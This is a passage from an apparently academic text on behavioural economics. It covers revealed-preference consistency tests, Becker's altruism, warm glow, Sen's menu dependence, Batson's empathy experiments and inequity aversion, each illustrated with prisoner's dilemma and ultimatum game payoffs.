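Both axioms count a person as inconsistent if he chooses differently between options he likes equally. Someone who doesn't care how he and a stranger divide 60 points might keep them all on Monday and half of them on Tuesday, which would violate the weak axiom. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, allows this. He violates GARP only if his choices show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that A is at least as good for him as B, and he also chooses B when A would have left part of his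 budget unspent.

Suppose a man divides 60 tokens between himself and a stranger in each of two tasks. In the first, a token is worth 2 points if he keeps it and 1 if he passes it on. In the second, these values are reversed.

| | Tokens kept | Tokens passed | His points | Stranger's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task, his choice | 10 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| First task, also possible | 25 | 35 | 50 | 35 |
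| Second task, his choice | 50 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Second task, also possible | 20 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

In the first task he chose 20 points for himself and 50 for the stranger over 50 and 35. The option he turned down is better than the 50 and 20 he chose in the second task, since he gets the same and the stranger gets more, so he must rank 20 and 50 above 50 and 20. But in the second task he turned down 20 and 80, which is better than 20 and 50 in the same way, so he must also rank 50 and 20 above 20 and 50. He gave generously when giving up 30 points gained the stranger only 15, and kept most of the tokens when it would have gained the stranger 60, and no single ranking fits both choices.

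This reasoning assumes that he prefers more points to fewer, both for himself and for the stranger. Without an assumption like this, a theorist could call him indifferent to everything, and no choices would ever conflict.

### Testing whether givers are consistent

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, gave these two tasks and several others to 176 volunteers from economics courses. Most participants made eight decisions, and those in the last session made eleven. In each decision, they divided 40 to 100 tokens with an anonymous participant. Each token was worth 1 to 4 points, depending on who received it, and each point was worth 10 cents. The experimenters carried out one of each person's decisions, chosen at random, so any decision could affect what participants were paid.

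Changing the value of the tokens changed the price of giving, which is the number of points the giver lost for each point the other person gained. This price ranged from a quarter of a point to 4 points. People gave more when it was lower, giving away an average of 12.8 out of 40 tokens when the price was a third of a point and 8.0 when it was 3 points.

Of the 176 participants, 158 violated none of the three axioms. Another 14 violated at least one, but a tiny change in their choices would have removed the violation. The other four had larger violations, and Andreoni and Miller considered three of these serious. They concluded that more than 98 percent of participants had chosen consistently with some well-behaved utility function.

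Andreoni and Miller also checked how easily someone could pass by chance. When they simulated 50,000 people choosing at random, 78 percent violated the axioms over eight decisions and 95 percent over eleven. The real participants did far better than that, although about one in five random choosers would have passed the shorter test. Real people can also choose inconsistently. In an earlier experiment with eight goods and ten budgets, which the paper cites, 95 percent of people violated GARP.

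Andreoni and Miller then looked for a utility function to fit each participant. Three simple functions fitted 43 percent of participants exactly, and the researchers assigned everyone else to the nearest of the three. The last column of the table applies each function to the 5, 3, 1, 0 game.

| What the person maximises | Exact fit | Exact or nearest fit | Best choice in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
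| His own payoff | 40 people | 47% | Defect |
| The smaller of the two payoffs | 25 people | 30% | Cooperate if the other is likely enough to |
| The sum of the two payoffs | 11 people | 22% | Cooperate |

Someone who maximises the smaller payoff always divides the points equally. In both tasks above, each person ends up with 40 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to him, mutual defection 1, and either unequal outcome 0, so he is in an assurance game. If we treat these numbers as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which the token tasks alone don't justify, he should cooperate when he thinks the chance that his partner will cooperate is more than one in four.

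Someone who maximises the sum of both people's payoffs gives away every token when tokens are worth more to the recipient than to him, and keeps every token when they are worth less. In the prisoner's dilemma he always cooperates, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if his partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if she defects.

If everyone played like the type nearest to them and expected about half of the others to cooperate, about 53 percent of people would cooperate. Gächter and colleagues found a similar rate among people who played once, but a much lower one in their companion experiment. The calculation is rough, but researchers can at least use a utility function fitted to one task to make a prediction about another, and that prediction could fail.

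Andreoni and Miller similarly tested their utility functions against an earlier experiment of their own, in which people played 200 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with randomly assigned partners. The functions predicted that people would cooperate between 6 and 22 percent of the time, and they cooperated 20 percent of the time. This partly answers Binmore's complaint that such functions don't predict behaviour in other games, but the predicted range is too wide for this to be a demanding test.

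A preference can be consistent without being kind. In the last session, 34 participants also received fixed divisions of tokens and chose how much every token would be worth, from nothing to 10 cents. Someone with 10 tokens whose partner had 130 could lower the value, which would reduce both people's earnings. Eight people lowered it at least once, usually when they had fewer tokens than their partner, and the choices of four of those eight still fitted a well-behaved preference.

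### What consistency leaves open

Andreoni and Miller introduced their experiment by asking whether unselfish behaviour is "indeed self-interested", by which they meant whether a well-behaved preference ordering can express it. These are different questions, and the experiment answers only the second. It shows that a single ranking of payoffs can summarise the choices of nearly all participants, but not that the givers were better off for giving.

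A person who always divides the points equally makes the same choices whether he acts from sympathy, commitment or habit. Sen later gave a more extreme example, which Martins quotes, of a person who always chooses what he values least. He would be consistent, but nobody would call him rational or think that his choices showed what was good for him.

Consistency is also less useful for predicting future choices than it seems. Blume and Easley point out that consistent choices from one collection of menus imply nothing about what someone will choose from a new one. To predict choices in the prisoner's dilemma from the token tasks, we had to assume that people who gave the tokens to whoever gained most from them wanted a large total, and would still want it in a different game. Blume and Easley observe that economists often praise rationality as mere consistency but in practice explain behaviour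 by what people believe and want.

Such assumptions can fail even when the payoffs stay the same. Andreoni and Miller's participants gave away 23 percent on average when a token was worth the same to both people. In two other experiments they mention, which used a "double blind" procedure for stricter anonymity, people gave only 9 and 15 percent. The experiments may have differed in other ways, but many people seem to care who can see their choices as well as how much each person gets, and a ranking of payoffs alone includes only the second concern.

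### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing something besides the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket because he doesn't want to seem greedy, but would have taken one if there had been two.

The guest revealed a preference for nothing over an apple when there was one apple, and the opposite preference when there were two, so he violated the weak axiom. Yet his behaviour makes sense to anyone who knows why he left the apple. Sen called this pattern menu dependence, because the guest's ranking of the same two options depends on what else he could have chosen. Osmani explains in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* that the guest can still have a clear ranking for each menu and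 choose the best option according to it.

Menu dependence can also have sources other than manners. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had earlier described a diner who chooses chicken when the restaurant offers chicken or steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. He may infer from the frog's legs that the kitchen is good enough to cook a steak well.

The same thing could happen in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player knows that his partner has cooperated, and he leaves her with 3 points because taking 5 for himself would leave her with nothing. If he is then given a third option, to take 5 and also fine her 5, leaving her with nothing is no longer the harshest thing he could do, and he may feel able to do it.

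Defenders of consistency can reply that Sen described the options badly, because taking the last apple and taking an apple when another remains are different acts. On that description, the guest ranks an apple with another remaining first, nothing second and the last apple third, and he never departs from that ranking. Many game theorists similarly insist that a game's payoffs should include everything that matters to the players. Lehtinen reports that Binmore wanted to put Sen's sympathy and commitment into the payoffs before analysing the game.

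This is a good reply about the apple, but the same method can make any choices consistent. The player discussed earlier took 3 each over the 5, the 5 over 1 each, and 1 each over 3 each. A theorist can describe the player's first choice as "3 each when the alternative was the 5" and the last option the player rejected as "3 each when the alternative was 1 each". If the theorist does this for every option, no option appears on more than one menu, so no two choices can conflict. The theorist can then give each chosen option a utility of 1 and each rejected one a utility of 0, as with a single choice.

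To avoid this, the theorist needs a rule about which differences between options count. He might admit only features that he can state without moral language, such as the number of apples left, and exclude "greedy". But he can state the day of the week without moral language too, so the rule would let it count, and a guest who took the last apple on Tuesdays and left it on Wednesdays would seem inconsistent to most of us. We count the apples and ignore the weekday because we know something about table manners and assume the guest cares about them. This supports Sen's argument, because the theorist is relying on the guest's reasons as well as his choices.

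Sen did not object to richer descriptions. Osmani explains that Sen wanted people to rank "comprehensive outcomes", which include how an outcome came about as well as what each person ends up with. But Sen used the chooser's reasons to decide what belongs in the description, which someone who treats utility purely as a record of choice cannot do.

Redescription can still be informative if the theorist fixes the descriptions beforehand and then tests them on new choices. If the guest leaves the last apple because he worries about his reputation, the theorist would expect him to take it when nobody will ever know, but not if he leaves it because he thinks someone else should have it. Martins notes that Sen drew a similar distinction in 1997 between protecting a reputation, which can serve a person's own later welfare, and following a social or moral rule, which may leave him worse off.

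## Other people's welfare and the pleasure of giving as parts of utility

Theorists can use a utility function to predict choices as well as record them if they decide beforehand what a person cares about. In the 1970s, Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, suggested that people care about what others receive as well as their own payoff. In 1989, James Andreoni added the satisfaction people get from the act of giving.

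### Becker's altruist

In the simplest version of Becker's proposal, a player's utility is his own payoff plus a weight, a, times the other player's payoff. A selfish player has a weight of 0, and a player with a weight of 1 cares about the other player's payoff as much as his own. Engineers have since given artificial agents the same formula. The table applies it to the 5, 3, 1, 0 game.

| | His utility | If a = 0 | If a = 1/2 | If a = 1 |
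|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 + 3a | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| He cooperates alone | 5a | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| He defects alone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 + a | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

If his partner defects, he gets 5a by cooperating and 1 + a by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when a is 1/4 or more. If she cooperates, he gets 3 + 3a by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so a must be at least 2/3. He needs less concern for her when she defects because by cooperating he then gives up 1 point and she gains 4, whereas when she cooperates he gives up 2 points and she gains 3.

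A player with a weight below 1/4 therefore always defects, and one with a weight above 2/3 always cooperates. Between these values he is playing chicken, and prefers to cooperate if the other player defects and defect if the other player cooperates. Moderate concern on both sides is therefore not enough to make mutual cooperation stable.

One question Sen's essay suggests is what conduct a theory would rule out. In this game, no value of a can make a player cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Salahshour and Couzin (2025) note in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, citing earlier experiments, that many people do behave this way. A dislike of unequal outcomes can explain this behavior, but a fixed weight can do so only if the payoffs are different. If mutual cooperation paid 4.5 instead of 3, a player would need a weight of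 only 1/9 to cooperate with a cooperator, but still 1/4 to cooperate with a defector. A player with a weight of 1/5 would then do whatever their partner did.

A theorist can also measure the weight without watching anyone play the game. In Andreoni and Miller's token tasks, someone with a weight of 2/3 would give away every token when he gives up less than 2/3 of a point for each point the other person gains, and keep them all when he gives up more. Some participants followed an all-or-nothing pattern like this, but others always divided the points equally, so this simple version of Becker's formula fits only some people.

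### What it means to be more altruistic

How much altruism a given value of *a* represents depends on what *a* multiplies. So far it has multiplied the other player's points. Economists often multiply her utility by *a* instead, but many different sets of utility numbers can represent the same ranking of outcomes. Dziewulski and Woźny (2026) point out in *On pure altruism* that the altruist's choices can change with the numbers a theorist picks.

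Suppose we replace the partner's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 with their square roots, about 2.24, 1.73, 1 and 0. Her ranking of the outcomes stays the same. But the weight a player must give her payoffs in order to cooperate rises from 1/4 to about 0.81 if she defects, and from 2/3 to about 1.15 if she cooperates. A player with a weight of 0.7 therefore cooperates under the first set of numbers and defects under the second, whatever the partner does.

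Dziewulski and Woźny therefore define altruism without using such numbers. They consider a parent whose choices affect a child, and they call one parent more altruistic than another if the child would always prefer the first parent's choices, whatever the child wants. A parent is altruistic if she is more altruistic than she would be if she ignored the child's wishes. They prove that a parent is altruistic in this sense exactly when she follows the Pareto principle, meaning that she acts on her own preferences and the child's whenever the two agree.

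This is a low standard, since even a parent who ignores the child never goes against a preference they share and so counts as a limiting case. Comparing two people is more useful. Suppose a player's partner has already cooperated and would rather he did too. A player who cooperates, leaving her with 3 points, makes a more altruistic choice than one who defects and leaves her with nothing. The definition doesn't extend to players who choose simultaneously, because only the parent acts in the model.

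### The Rotten Kid theorem

Becker also argued that one altruist can make selfish people cooperate, a result he called the Rotten Kid theorem. Suppose a selfish son depends on gifts from his mother, who cares about his welfare as well as her own. If he does something that lowers the family's total income, she has less to give him. Under certain conditions, he therefore does best by maximizing that total, even if he earns less himself.

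The fixed weight used above can't describe the mother. With a weight a of less than 1, she would never give him a point, because she would lose 1 and gain only a. An extra point has to add less to her utility when the person receiving it already has many. For example, if she maximises the product of their final points, she will want them to have equal amounts.

Suppose this mother has 10 points of her own, plays the 5, 3, 1, 0 game with her son, and then gives him enough points to make their totals equal.

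| | Total, including her 10 points | Son's final share |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 16 | 8 |
| Only one cooperates | 15 | 7.5 |
| Both defect | 12 | 6 |

The son now gains by cooperating, whatever his mother does, although he cares only about himself. From his choices alone, we would infer that he gives her welfare a weight of at least 2/3, but the true weight is 0.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

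- **She gives after he acts.** If she handed over the money before the game, he would have no further reason to cooperate.
- **She can afford to give whatever he does.** Without her 10 points, a son who exploited her cooperation would have 5 and she would have nothing. She would want him to share, but she couldn't make him, so he would defect.
- **Her gifts cover everything he cares about.** Suppose that a day's work by the son would add 4 points to the family's income, but the effort is as bad for him as losing 3. The family would gain overall. If she divides only the money, however, he gets 2 of the 4 points and is better off staying in bed.

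### When concern for others does harm

Altruism can't reduce the total payoff in the standard game, because selfish players already reach the outcome with the lowest total. The economist Kenneth Corts showed in 2006 that altruism can reduce the total in other games, where altruists may face a coordination problem that selfish people would not have.

In a simple case, two colleagues are each deciding whether to switch to a new computer program. If both switch, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 2. If only one switches, he gets 3 and the other, who can no longer open his colleague's files, gets 0. Selfish colleagues both switch, because each gets 3 by switching whatever the other does. Their total is then 6.

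Now suppose that each gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.6. If both have the new program, neither wants to go back. But if both have the old one, each values keeping it at 3.2 (2 plus 0.6 times 2) and switching alone at only 3, because switching would leave his colleague stranded. So both may keep the old program, for a total payoff of 4, out of consideration for each other. They could solve the problem by talking, which selfish colleagues wouldn't need to do.

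Povey (2014), in *The Limits to Altruism*, describes how members of a trade union or a business lobby may make sacrifices for one another that impose larger losses on everyone else. He also argues, using a model of punishment, that too much altruism can be harmful even when it extends to everyone. One likely reason is that people who care about a wrongdoer are reluctant to punish him, and he may count on this when he decides what to do.

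### Why such a weight might persist

Someone who cares about other people's payoffs sometimes gives up his own. If people with higher payoffs have more children, or if others copy them, we might expect selfish people to eventually replace him. Salahshour and Couzin tested this reasoning with a model in which players' concern for others evolves, and the players choose rationally given that concern.

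The researchers simulated 10,000 players who all started out selfish. Each player chose an equilibrium strategy for the game with both players' concern for each other included in the payoffs, but his number of offspring depended only on his material payoff. Offspring inherited their parent's degree of concern, except for about one in a thousand, who received a random one. The payoff for mutual cooperation varied, while the others were 5, 1 and 0, as in the standard game.

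Cooperation evolved only when the payoff for mutual cooperation was above 4. At the usual payoff of 3, defectors took over. Above 4, certain levels of concern for others make a player cooperate with altruists and defect against selfish players, so selfish players miss out on cooperation and lose their advantage. When selfish players are rare, unconditional cooperators do slightly better than these conditional cooperators and spread. This makes the population easier to exploit, so selfish players return and the cycle starts again.

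The model requires players to know how altruistic their partners are, since otherwise they couldn't single out altruists for reward. Salahshour and Couzin think this may be realistic in small groups or where people have reputations, but strangers who meet once and anonymously don't have this knowledge. The results therefore only weakly support the idea that evolution explains cooperation in the standard game. At most, people may have acquired a concern for others while living among neighbours who knew them, and kept it when dealing with strangers.

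### Andreoni's warm glow

Andreoni called the satisfaction of giving a "warm glow". In the prisoner's dilemma, we can represent it as a bonus, w, added to a player's utility whenever he cooperates. Against a defector he then gets w by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he does better to cooperate if w is more than 1. Against a cooperator he gets 3 + w by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so w must be more than 2. If w is between 1 and 2, he does better to cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, so he is again playing chicken. No value of w can make him cooperate only with cooperators.

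A warm glow and a concern for the partner can therefore lead to the same choices in this game. To separate them, we could tell the player that his partner will get 3 points whatever he does. If his only reason to cooperate was concern for the partner's payoff, he will now defect, because cooperating lowers his own payoff and does nothing for hers. A player who enjoys the act of cooperating itself will still cooperate if his bonus is large enough.

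Economists use a similar idea to study gifts to charity. Suppose a woman has 40 dollars and a charity has 10 dollars from other donors. She gives 15, which leaves 25 for herself and 25 for the charity, the division she likes best. The government then taxes her 5 dollars and gives the money to the same charity. If she cares only about how much she and the charity end up with, she will cut her gift to 10 dollars, and each will have 25 as before. The government's contribution has crowded out an equal amount of private giving.

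If she also enjoys giving, she will cut her gift by less, because paying a tax doesn't produce the same glow. She might cut it by 4 dollars, so that the charity ends up with 26. Economists would call this 80 percent crowding out.

Experimenters have usually found that crowding out is incomplete. In one study, Gary Bolton and Elena Katok divided 20 dollars between two people, either 18 and 2 or 15 and 5, and let the one with more give some to the other. Someone who cared only about the final division would have given 3 dollars less in the second case, but gifts fell by only about 74 percent of that amount. Other estimates range from no crowding out to complete crowding out. One team found both extremes, depending on how the experimenters described the tax, even though the amounts of money were the same.

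### Separating altruism from warm glow

Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, showed that a single measurement of this kind can't tell us how much each motive matters. They illustrated the problem with a person whose utility is

(1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

where x is what she keeps, G is the total the charity receives, and g is her own gift. The weight α represents her concern for what the charity achieves, and β represents her warm glow. The logarithm, ln, makes each extra dollar worth less than the one before.

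Suppose a donor has 40 dollars, others have given 10, and researchers measure crowding out of 80 percent. This fits a person with α = 0.40 and β = 0.10, whose main motive is altruism. It also fits someone with equal weights of 0.35, or someone with α = 0 and β = 0.80, who doesn't care what the charity achieves. The last person gives away 80 percent of her after-tax income for the glow alone, so she gives 80 cents less for every dollar of tax. If someone else gave more and she were not taxed, her donation would not change.

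The researchers therefore measured crowding out twice, once when others had given little and once when they had given a lot. An altruist's help matters less to her when the charity already has plenty of money, but her warm glow doesn't depend on how much others have given. If people have both motives, crowding out should fall as other people's gifts rise.

To control how much the recipient got from others, the researchers created a separate charity for each participant. They worked with the American Red Cross, which helps families after house fires, and paired each participant with a child from one of these families. A foundation gave a fixed amount to buy books for the child, and the participant could add to it. Nobody else contributed, so the participant controlled the final total. Participants made decisions under six combinations of their own money and the foundation's gift.

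Crowding out was almost complete when the foundation gave little and incomplete when it gave more, a statistically significant difference. If the researchers had tested only the smaller amount, they would have concluded that the participants were pure altruists. In the earlier working paper, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) reported that warm glow was weak and altruism explained most of the giving.

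This is better evidence for warm glow than a number fitted to each gift after it is made, because the theory predicted the direction of the change and could have been wrong. But the prediction depends on assumptions about the shape of the utility function, for example that the value of each extra dollar declines in a regular way. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues acknowledge that without such restrictions the theory makes almost no testable predictions.

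The experiment also doesn't show that the second motive is a feeling. The term β ln g means that a person cares about her own gift as well as the total. She might enjoy giving, or she might take no pleasure in it but believe that she ought to do her share. Either motive would make her keep giving when the foundation gave more.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

People may also help to stop feeling bad. The social psychologist Daniel Batson and his collaborators spent decades testing this and other selfish explanations of helping. Batson thought empathy, by which he meant compassion and similar feelings for someone in need, makes people want to help for the other person's sake. An egoist could reply that empathy is unpleasant and people help to get rid of it.

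Batson realised that the two explanations predict different behaviour when people can walk away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes a 1981 experiment in which students watched a recording of an actor playing Elaine, a young woman receiving electric shocks at random intervals. The students thought they were seeing her live. Elaine said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each student whether they would take her place.

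Batson's team told some students that they could leave if they refused, and others that they would have to watch eight more rounds if they refused. They also gave each student a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, that showed values either very similar to the student's own or very different, because people tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them.

A student who only wanted to end his own discomfort should have left when he could. Students with little empathy for Elaine did help less when escape was easy. But those with more empathy were willing to take her place whether or not they could leave, and the team found the same pattern in several other experiments. When the team told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even those with high empathy helped less if they could leave. This doesn't rule out altruism, since someone can care about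 Elaine and still care more about avoiding severe pain.

The most obvious egoist reply is that leaving the room may not end the discomfort, because a student who feels for Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could forget the victim. Empathy still led people to help when they expected to forget the victim easily.

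Another reply is that people help because they fear disapproval. Batson's team tested this by having participants read notes from Janet, a lonely student who wanted a friend. The team told some participants that nobody would know if they refused to meet her, and others that both Janet and the experimenter would know. In both cases, participants asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered more help than those asked to read the notes objectively.

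Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued that empathy blurs the distinction between oneself and the other person, so that helping her is a way of helping oneself. Their evidence was that participants chose pictures of overlapping circles to describe the relationship and used the word "we". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this shows at most that people feel close or similar to someone, not that they think they are the same person. Someone who saves for her own old age is prudent because she will be the one who spends the money, but nobody in these experiments believed she was the person she was helping.

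Other explanations are harder to rule out. The participants who thought nobody would know may have believed that God would, and some may have helped because they accepted a rule that one should help people in need. The second explanation would count against egoism without supporting Batson, because a person can want to follow a rule without ultimately wanting his own good or anyone else's. The link between empathy and helping is fairly secure, since McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed it in 2018 with 680 participants. The experiments also make it unlikely that participants helped just to relieve their own distress. But they don't show that everyone who helps, or cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, does so from empathy.

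### Nozick's symbolic utility

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that an act can also be valuable for what it stands for. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he proposed that we value an act by a weighted sum of three kinds of utility. Causal utility depends on what the act would bring about. Evidential utility depends on what the act is evidence of, for example that a partner who thinks as I do will probably cooperate too. Symbolic utility depends on what the act expresses, such as being a cooperative person. A voter might get symbolic utility from taking part in an election his vote will not decide.

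The philosopher Gerald Gaus objected that the payoffs of a game should already include everything the players care about. If cooperating has symbolic value, we should add that value to the payoffs, which changes the game. For example, if the value is more than 2 points but arises only when both players cooperate, the game becomes an assurance game.

Nozick tried to answer a version of this objection. He argued that we can't represent symbolic value by adding a fixed amount to an act's value, because what the act means depends on the alternatives. Cooperating with a cooperator for a payoff of 3 may express fairness if defecting would have yielded 5, but it might express only good sense if defecting would have yielded 2.

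This is a good argument against using the same bonus in every game, but it doesn't answer Gaus. A theorist could work out what cooperation means in each game and then add the appropriate value. Cooperating can keep its symbolic value even when this gives it the higher utility, because the player still gives up 2 points of material payoff, and the meaning of his act can depend on that sacrifice.

More seriously, Nozick gives no rule for deciding how much an act is worth as a symbol. Defecting can also be a symbol, of toughness or independence, so a theorist who can assign these values after seeing what people chose can explain any choice. To test such an explanation, the theorist would have to ask people beforehand what cooperation and defection would express in several different games, and then see whether their answers predicted their choices.

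### Whether the giver is better off

Even a term that predicts behaviour may reveal little about a person's welfare. A player with a weight of 1 gets a utility of 6 from cooperating with a cooperator and 5 from defecting, whether cooperating makes him better off, as it does Sen's sympathetic person, or worse off.

Povey partly avoids this ambiguity by separating a person's utility from his "felicity", the part that comes from goods that directly benefit him economically. An altruist maximises a weighted sum of his own felicity and other people's. In the example, if points stand for felicity, the cooperator accepts 3 instead of 5, but his utility rises from 5 to 6. Povey warns against counting the absence of guilt as felicity, because we could then describe every altruist as serving himself.

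This still shows the sacrifice, but felicity that excludes guilt is not a complete measure of welfare, because guilt makes people unhappy. Povey also deliberately leaves out motives, using the same formula for someone who acts from guilt, concern for others or duty to God.

Behavioural economists do something similar when they call an act altruistic if it costs the person doing it and benefits someone else. Schefczyk and Peacock (2010) explain in *Altruism as a Thick Concept* that these economists don't subtract the warm glow from the cost, so a donation can count as altruistic even if the donor loves making it. Schefczyk and Peacock object that this definition counts accidents as altruism. Someone who leaves a favourite book on a bus, where a stranger finds and enjoys it, has lost something and benefited another person, but he has not been altruistic.

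One proposal is that an altruist must aim to benefit someone else at his own expense, and have good reason to expect both the other person's gain and his own loss. Someone who buys a ticket in a charity lottery can expect to lose money and the charity to gain it, but she usually isn't an altruist, because she buys the ticket hoping to win. On this view, a donor who gives for a child's sake and enjoys it is still an altruist, but one who gives only for the enjoyment is not, even if both give the same amount.

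## Fairness as a preference

People in experiments will pay to make another person poorer, usually when they think that person has treated them unfairly. Neither concern for other people's payoffs nor enjoyment of giving would give them a reason to do this. In the 1990s, economists began to model this behaviour as a preference for fairness, which can lead the same person to help one partner and harm another. It can also explain why a player in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game would cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, which a fixed concern for others or a fixed warm glow could not.

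### The ultimatum game

The best-known evidence comes from the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced in 1982. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose there are 10 points to divide. A responder who cares only about her own points will accept an offer of 1, because 1 is more than 0. A selfish proposer who expects this will offer as little as he can.

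People rarely play the ultimatum game as self-interest predicts. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) collects results from several countries. Between 60 and 80 percent of offers gave the responder 40 to 50 percent of the money, and only 3 percent gave her less than 20 percent. Responders often rejected low offers, and the lower the offer, the more likely they were to reject it. The pattern also held in an Indonesian experiment in which the sum equalled three months of the participants' income, so it doesn't depend on low stakes.

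A generous offer can be selfish, because a proposer may offer more just to avoid rejection. The dictator game removes this fear, since the other person has to take whatever she is offered. When Robert Forsythe and colleagues ran it, about 20 percent of people gave nothing, 60 percent gave something, but less than half, and 20 percent gave half. Fear of rejection is therefore not the only reason people share.

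Rejections are harder to reconcile with self-interest. The responder moves last, so she knows what she is giving up, and if she will never meet the proposer again, she cannot gain by seeming tough. Altruism doesn't explain them either. If she rejects 2 points out of 10, she loses 2 and the proposer loses 8, so giving his payoff any positive weight adds to her reasons to accept. Chhabra, Deshmukh and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game*, likewise found that artificial agents that gave some weight to each other's payoffs kept almost everything as proposers and accepted anything as responders. The researchers had to add a separate standard of fairness to get more equal divisions.

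### A dislike of unequal outcomes

Fehr and Schmidt suggested that some people dislike inequality between themselves and others, and will pay to reduce it. They called this inequity aversion. If a player receives x and the other player receives y, his utility is

x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The weight α measures how much a player minds being behind, and β how much he minds being ahead. Only one of the two deductions can apply at a time, and neither applies when the payoffs are equal. Engineers have since used this formula to set the rewards of learning agents.

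Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is at least 0 but less than 1, because someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce his lead. They also assumed that α is at least as large as β. They based this second assumption on an earlier study by George Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Max Bazerman, who asked people to rank different divisions of money between themselves and someone else. People strongly disliked receiving less than the other person, and many disliked receiving more, though not as much.

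The formula also needs a standard of comparison. Fehr and Schmidt used equal payoffs, which makes sense in a laboratory where strangers receive their roles at random, but may not work elsewhere. In interviews by the economist Truman Bewley, for example, workers at firms without a union compared their pay with that of colleagues, not with pay at other firms.

In the ultimatum game, α determines which offers a responder rejects. Accepting 2 points out of 10 leaves her 6 points behind the proposer, so it is worth 2 − 6α to her, while rejecting is worth 0. She rejects the offer if α is more than 1/3. The smallest offer she will accept is 10α/(1 + 2α), which is 2.5 points if α is 1/2, about 3.3 if α is 1 and about 4.4 if α is 4.

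However large α is, this number never reaches 5, so the theory rules out rejecting half or more. But CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* reports that responders in Papua New Guinea commonly rejected offers of more than half of the money. For someone to turn down 6 points out of 10, β would have to be above 3, but the theory limits it to 1. These responders may have disliked inequality that much, or they may have been avoiding the obligation that comes with a large gift.

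A proposer's β determines how much he offers when the other player cannot reject the offer. Giving away a point reduces his own payoff by 1 and his lead by 2, so he will give half if β is above 1/2 and nothing if it is below. The model therefore predicts that everyone in the dictator game will give either half or nothing, but most of Forsythe's participants gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt accepted that the data refute this prediction. They proposed making the last term a curve, so that each extra point of a large lead bothers people more than each point of a small one. This change can explain intermediate amounts, but choosing the shape of the curve also lets a theorist fit many more patterns of giving.

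The formula does better at explaining why fairness matters in some settings and not in others. Alvin Roth and colleagues ran a game in four countries in which nine proposers competed to make an offer to one responder, who could accept only the highest. Within five or six rounds, the responder was getting everything. A proposer who dislikes inequality can't prevent it here, because if he makes a modest offer, someone else will outbid him and leave him with nothing, so he may as well try to win. Selfish proposers would do the same, so we can't tell from selfish behaviour in a market whether people care about fairness.

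### Inequity aversion in the prisoner's dilemma

The table applies the formula to the standard game.

| | His utility | α = 0, β = 0 | α = 1/2, β = 1/4 | α = 1, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| He cooperates alone | −5α | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |
| He defects alone | 5 − 5β | 5 | 3.75 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If his partner cooperates, defecting gains him 2 points but puts him 5 ahead of her. Cooperating is at least as good when 5β is at least 2, that is, when β is at least 0.4. If she defects, he does better to defect too, whatever his weights, because cooperating would lose him a point and put him 5 behind. A player with a β above 0.4 is therefore in an assurance game. With a β of 0.6, exploiting a cooperator is worth 2 to him instead of 5, the same change we earlier attributed to shame.

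The same dislike of inequality makes cooperation riskier for the player in the last column. If he cooperates alone, he ends up 5 points behind, which feels to him like losing 5 more. He should cooperate only if he thinks there is at least a 6 in 7 chance, or about 86 percent, that his partner will. Even if his α were 0.6, the lowest the theory allows for someone with his β, he would need to be 80 percent sure.

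He can be more confident if the players take turns. Suppose his partner is selfish, moves first and knows his preferences. He will copy her move, so she will get 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. She therefore cooperates, although she doesn't care about fairness. If she doesn't know his preferences, she should still cooperate as long as she thinks there is more than a 1 in 3 chance that he will cooperate in return.

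Fehr and Schmidt predicted from this that first movers will cooperate more often than players who choose simultaneously. They cited experiments by Watabe, Hayashi and their colleagues that found this, and also found that second movers often repaid cooperation but almost never cooperated with a defector. In the standard game, Becker's altruist would cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator if his weight on the other player's payoff were between 1/4 and 2/3, so here a dislike of inequality fits the evidence better.

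### Rabin's fairness equilibrium

People often care why someone treated them well or badly, as well as what they ended up with. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, built a theory on the idea that people want to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. In this theory, a player's utility depends partly on what he believes about the other player's intentions.

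Rabin first defined a player's kindness to his partner as the partner's payoff minus an equitable payoff, all divided by the difference between the most and the least the player could have given her. The equitable payoff is halfway between her highest and lowest payoffs, excluding any outcome where another available outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

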